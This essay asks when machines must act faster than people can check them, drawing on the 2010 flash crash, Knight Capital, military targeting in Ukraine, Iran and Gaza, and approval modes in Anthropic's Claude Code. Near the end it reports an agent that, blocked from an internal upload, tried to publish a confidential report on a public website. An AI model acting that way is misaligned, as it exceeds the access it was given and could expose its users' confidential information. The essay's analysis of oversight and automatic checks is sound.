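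The trouble centred on the E-Mini, a futures contract that follows the S&P 500 share index. At 2:32 p.m. a fund manager started a program to sell a very large number of them. According to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*, the program aimed to sell 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. High-frequency traders, whose software buys and sells in fractions of a second, absorbed the sales for nine minutes, then sold aggressively themselves for the next three. This raised the trading volume, so the fund manager's program sold faster. With few other buyers left, the high-frequency traders then traded contracts back and forth with each other for about a minute and a half.

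At 2:45:28 the Chicago Mercantile Exchange's software paused E-Mini trading for five seconds. The exchange designed this "stop logic" to interrupt chains of stop-loss orders, instructions to sell automatically if the price falls to a certain level. Each sale can push the price low enough to trigger the next. During the pause, traders could enter, change or cancel orders, but the exchange completed no trades. Selling pressure eased, more buyers appeared, and prices stabilised when trading resumed (Drum, 2010).

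CME Group (2010), which owns the exchange, credits the pause with the recovery. It has an obvious interest in that explanation, but slides that SEC (2010) staff presented later that month also date the rebound from the pause. One crash cannot prove that prices would have kept falling without the pause. But FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* reports that the fund manager's program went on selling until 2:51, while the market was rising. The original cause was still there, so the pause probably helped by breaking the loop between the programs.

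The five-second halt was too short for anyone to work out why prices were falling, but longer halts allow time for this. After the crash of 1987, a panel recommended market-wide "circuit breakers", which Financial Advisor describes as a time-out for investors to evaluate the situation and resist panic. None triggered on 6 May 2010, because the market did not fall far enough. The SEC then added pauses for individual shares and later lowered the thresholds for market-wide halts.

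| Halt | What triggers it | Length | What people can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| E-Mini stop logic, 2010 | A chain of stop-loss orders about to push the price too far | 5 seconds | Very little; their programs can adjust orders |
| Single-share pause, from June 2010 | A 10% move within five minutes | 5 minutes | Look for a faulty order or program |
| Market-wide halt, current rules | A fall of 7%, and again at 13% | Normally 15 minutes | Read the news, consult clients, switch off software |
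| Market-wide closure, current rules | A fall of 20% | Rest of the day | Reconsider the whole position |

A halt can also make things worse, because traders who expect one may rush to sell before it starts. China introduced circuit breakers in January 2016 and abandoned them within a week, after they had closed the market early on two days. Kiplinger's *Lessons from the May 6 Flash Crash* points out that fast traders use pauses of their own, and that the result is disastrous if they all leave the market at once. This happened to many shares on 6 May. Even as the E-Mini recovered, some had so few buyers that they sold for a penny. A shared halt avoids this by stopping buyers and sellers together.

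Firms trade this fast because they compete. Someone saving for retirement gains almost nothing if a trade happens a millisecond sooner, but the firm that reacts first to news takes the profit, so a firm that had a person check every trade would lose to its rivals. *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (2015), by the economists Eric Budish, Peter Cramton and John Shim, proposes that exchanges collect orders and match them in batches, for example ten times a second, so that arriving a microsecond earlier would rarely matter. A tenth of a second is still far too short for a person to check a trade, but the proposal shows that a rule for all firms can remove the reward for speed when any firm that slowed down alone would lose business.

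### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

On 1 August 2012, faulty software at the brokerage Knight Capital sent over 4 million orders to the market in 45 minutes while processing 212 customer orders. The SEC (2013) found that staff had installed new code incorrectly, which activated an old, defective function in the program that routed orders to exchanges. The function could not detect when it had filled an order, so it kept sending more. Knight eventually lost more than $460 million.

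Before the market opened, Knight's systems had sent 97 emails that identified an error. Knight had not designed them as alerts, and its staff did not act on them. Quimbee's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* notes that orders kept going out while staff searched for the fault. At one point they removed the new code from the servers where it was working properly, which made the problem worse.

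Knight could have stopped at any moment without harming anyone, since 212 customers would only have had to wait for their trades. But it had no automatic limit, and the SEC criticised it for, among other things, not comparing the orders leaving the router with the orders that had come in. If Knight had set the router to shut down after sending 100 orders for every customer order, it would have stopped after about 14 seconds at that morning's average rate of about 1,500 orders a second. Staff could then have spent the whole morning looking for the fault. Only a machine could stop the router that quickly, but it wouldn't need to weigh any moral considerations to do so.

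### The argument from an enemy's speed

The case for removing people from military decisions is stronger than the case for removing them from trading, because an exchange can halt every trader at once and nobody can do that to two armies. An opinion article in The Cipher Brief sets out the military case using a cycle of observing, interpreting, deciding and acting. Software can observe and interpret almost instantly, but a person still needs seconds or minutes to decide. An enemy that lets its machines decide could therefore act many times before the other side had approved one response.

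The strongest form of the argument that the speed is forced concerns the people the military is supposed to protect. If waiting for human approval means that a defence always comes too late, those people die, and the approval step has made no one safer. A government may dislike removing that step and still have no choice, because it cannot verify that its enemy has kept a person in the loop.

The Cipher Brief article limits the argument to certain decisions and begins with cyberattacks. It cites the Zero Day Clock, an industry tracker of the average time between the disclosure of a software vulnerability and the first observed attack that uses it. That time fell below a year around 2021, below a month in 2025, and below a week, then a day, in 2026. The tracker projects that it will fall to an hour by the end of 2026 and a minute by 2028.

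These figures support faster repairs, but an average of a day still leaves time for an engineer to spend an hour reviewing a repair, though the projected times would not. Automatic repairs can also do damage. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike automatically distributed a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Sending it to a small number of machines first would have revealed the fault before it reached the rest. If an attack would arrive within a minute, a defender can often let software isolate the threatened computers, which is easy to reverse, and leave the permanent repair to a person.

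The enemy's speed puts much more time pressure on some battlefield decisions than on others. Another article in The Cipher Brief, about Ukraine, compares two systems. Octopus is a drone that intercepts Russian drones in flight without anyone approving each interception. During a mass attack, people could die while it waited for approval. Avengers is software that searches video for Russian equipment. It can identify up to 12,000 items a week, and people check them before anyone attacks. One risk, according to the article, is that exhausted staff will end up approving whatever the software proposes.

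That danger is real, but the number of staff is a choice. If checking one item takes five minutes, 12,000 items take 1,000 hours, or one 40-hour week for 25 analysts. Some of the equipment will move before anyone checks it, and a target that escapes may kill someone later. Even so, an analyst can do much more in five minutes than a C-RAM operator can in half a second. The article itself recommends human approval for slow, high-stakes decisions and supervised autonomy for defence against large, fast attacks.

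In *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain* (War on the Rocks), Summers (2026) accepts that Western militaries cannot keep their present form of oversight if software selects targets at machine speed, and concludes that they should redesign it. He says allied governments should agree beforehand which judgments stay with people, and should use the same technology to improve the checking. He treats automated air defence as a narrow exception because people set its limits in advance. He also argues that good oversight is a strategic advantage, since the alliance's influence depends partly on its reputation for restraint.

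The Cipher Brief's article on machine speed poses a dilemma for such checks. There is little point in using the machine if reviewers repeat its work, and little point in having reviewers if they don't. But a reviewer can check one or two facts that the machine is likely to get wrong, such as whether a building has changed its use, without repeating the rest of the work.

The 2026 war between the United States and Iran shows why it matters whether speed is forced or chosen. NDTV's *War In The Time Of AI* reports that American forces, using software to identify and rank targets, struck 1,000 on the first day and more than 13,000 in all. A person gave the final approval. On 28 February a strike on a girls' primary school in Minab killed more than 150 people, most of them children, and later investigations raised questions about outdated intelligence. This does not establish that AI caused the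 mistake, but a school does not move, so if old intelligence was to blame, an analyst could have spent another hour checking recent pictures without losing anything. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) covers a September hearing in Washington where critics worried more broadly that people can no longer check targets as fast as software finds them.

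Speed can also harm the side that has it. Mackiewicz (2026) warns in *AI, Human Judgment, And Decision Reliability In High‑Tempo Military Operations* that AI brings fabricated outputs and misclassified objects along with a faster tempo. Paul Scharre has described the danger of a "flash war", in which two countries' autonomous systems respond to each other as trading programs did in the 2010 flash crash. Nobody has seen a flash war, so it remains hypothetical. An exchange could interrupt the trading programs, but enemies would need some kind of agreement to interrupt their systems, and the Geneva talks have yet to produce one.

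A country can also reduce the pressure unilaterally by making it safe to wait. Nuclear powers put missiles on submarines partly so that they could retaliate after an attack and would not have to fire on a warning alone. In September 1983, Soviet satellites reported five American missiles on their way, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm. Backup networks, dispersed aircraft and stronger shelters make it safer for conventional forces to wait, but they don't help against a rocket that is already falling on a town.

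### Twenty seconds per target in Gaza

Reports from Gaza describe reviews as short as a missile operator's, although the targets were often not about to leave. In April 2024, +972 Magazine and its partner Local Call published interviews with six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers about a system called Lavender. According to Meyer's summary in *Israel’s reported use of AI in its Gaza war* (2024), Lavender scored almost everyone in Gaza on their resemblance to known militants, and at one point its list of potential targets had as many as 37,000 names. The officers knew it was wrong about one time in ten, but said they spent only seconds on each person, mostly confirming that the target was a man. Meyer notes that his own publication could not verify their accounts.

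One officer described spending 20 seconds on each target and approving dozens a day, with "zero added-value as a human", according to Guardian coverage quoted in Magzter's *'The Machine Did It Coldly'*. Truthdig's *Israel Using AI to Write Kill Lists in Gaza* reports that the purpose was to remove a "human bottleneck".

The Israeli military (IDF, 2024) says it is completely false that its systems select targets by themselves. Its statement, updated in October 2026, describes Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence. It says that an analyst must independently examine the evidence, an authorised officer must approve the target, and a commander then decides on each strike after an individual assessment of the expected harm to civilians. The Israeli academics Tal Mimran and Gal Dahan give a similar account in *Expedient or Reckless?* (Opinio Juris, 2024), in which legal advisers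 and senior intelligence officers examine the recommendations in a "target room".

The IDF describes what its procedures require, and the officers describe what they say they did, so both accounts could be partly true. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, concludes that outsiders cannot settle the matter without access to the systems. It also says the large number of strikes makes a thorough review of each one unlikely. That is reasonable indirect evidence, but it does not confirm the figure of 20 seconds.

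If the 20-second figure is right, people chose that speed. At 20 seconds each, 37,000 names take about 206 hours to review, so ten officers could finish in three ordinary working days. At 20 minutes each, 50 officers working ordinary weeks would need a little over six weeks. The officers also said that other software tracked when a listed man had gone home so that the air force could bomb him there, which would have given the army time to read his file while it waited. Delay could still have led to Israeli deaths, because a militant left alone for a month may fight during that month, but that risk is a reason to hire more reviewers or start with the most dangerous people.

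The pace was also a long-standing aim. GRIP's *Algorithmic targeting* (2025) traces it to a pre-war military plan to reduce the time between detecting a target and destroying it to "within seconds". This makes sense for a rocket launcher about to fire. In +972 Magazine's *Why human agency is still central to Israel’s AI-powered warfare*, Zach Campbell of Human Rights Watch said that people decided how the army used such systems. The officers said that commanders had also accepted more civilian deaths per strike than before, and extra time would not have corrected that decision.

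### Approving the actions of AI agents

Software agents that write code and operate computers raise the same problem in offices. Claude Code, made by the AI company Anthropic, can edit files, run commands and use other programs. By default, it originally asked the user to approve each action, which put a human in the loop. Users can also let it proceed and interrupt it if something looks wrong, which puts them on the loop.

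In Anthropic's February 2026 study of how people use the agent, users moved with experience from approving each action to letting it run and interrupting when needed. New users approve everything automatically in about 20 per cent of sessions, according to The Decoder, and by about 750 sessions the share is over 40 per cent. Interruptions also rise, from 5 per cent of the agent's turns to about 9 per cent, according to jc-aiwiki. That is to be expected, since someone who approves every action has less need to interrupt, but it doesn't show that users interrupt at the right moments. Half of all turns last under about 45 seconds, but by January 2026 the longest ran for over 45 minutes, and few people watch a screen for that long.

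Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97 per cent of requests to run an action, and that a quarter of interactive sessions start with approval switched off. The approval rate alone is weak evidence of carelessness, because most commands are harmless. An experiment with 1,053 paid testers gives better evidence. While they worked on a coding task, Anthropic replaced one approval request with an obviously dangerous command, and only 13.6 per cent refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent when the command appeared early in a session, but only about 5 per cent when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

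Anthropic's alternative, "auto mode", has a second program check each action and block those that look destructive or irreversible. It blocked 89 per cent of the same commands. The testers caught six that it missed, so requiring both checks would have blocked only 89.6 per cent. In August 2026 Anthropic made auto mode the default for individual subscribers and small teams.

Anthropic ran the experiment on its own product, and the testers were not working on code they cared about. A developer might check a command more carefully if it could delete their own company's records. Still, Mackworth and Bainbridge would have predicted the fall in attention over a session. The automatic check also missed 11 per cent of the commands, which is far too many for an action that could do serious damage.

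Very few of these decisions are urgent. In one case at Anthropic, an agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public website instead. Auto mode blocked this and asked the user what to do. Waiting would only have delayed the report, while publishing it could have permanently exposed confidential information. An agent's speed is mostly a convenience to its user, though a valuable one, because an agent that stops every minute is not much help.

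It is more useful to ask which actions deserve a person's attention. Suppose an agent makes 100 requests a day. At ten seconds each, reviewing them takes about 17 minutes, and by the end the user is hardly reading. In the same time, the user could spend more than three minutes on each of the five most serious requests, provided the software picks the right five. Developers already make such choices by writing rules that let some commands run without approval, but the rules are often too broad. By June 2026, about 43 per cent of Claude Code's active command-line users had rules such as "allow any Python program", which permits almost anything. Anthropic is stricter about a few actions. Claude Code's auto mode is meant never to approve sending private code or passwords outside the company, and a user who wants to do so has to leave auto mode or run the command personally.

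People seem to think harder about larger questions. When Claude Code proposes a plan before starting work, users reject it 39 per cent of the time, compared with 3 per cent for single actions. Many of those rejections may be about taste rather than safety, but a plan at least gives the user something to judge.

Reviewing each action becomes impractical when agents work in large groups. If 1,000 agents each take one action a minute and a person needs ten seconds to check an action, about 167 people would have to work without a break to keep up. Whoever starts that many agents has to limit in advance what the agents can access.

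### Four sources of speed

Physics, an adversary, competition and convenience can each make a machine act faster than a person, and each justifies something different:

| Source of the speed | Example | What waiting would cost | What the speed justifies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physics | A child runs in front of a car | An injury or death | The machine acts alone, within limits that people set beforehand |
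| An adversary | Rockets or drones attack a town | Lives, if the defence comes too late | Automatic defence against the attack itself, but not automatic choice of whom to attack in return |
| Competition | Trading firms race to react to news | Profit, for any firm that slows down alone | Automatic trading with automatic limits, and common rules that slow everyone |
| Convenience | A user switches off an agent's approval requests | Working time | Automation of harmless or reversible actions only |

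In many cases, the need for speed has more than one source. Physics determines a rocket's flight time, although an enemy fired it. Competition can also endanger people, for instance if a hospital group has to cut its nurses' checking time to match a rival's prices. A minimum standard for all hospitals would then protect patients without ruining the group that follows it.

An earlier choice can also force a machine to decide quickly, as when a car passes a school too fast or an army has too few people to direct its drones. The machine may then have to act alone, but the people who set the speed or the staffing are responsible for that.
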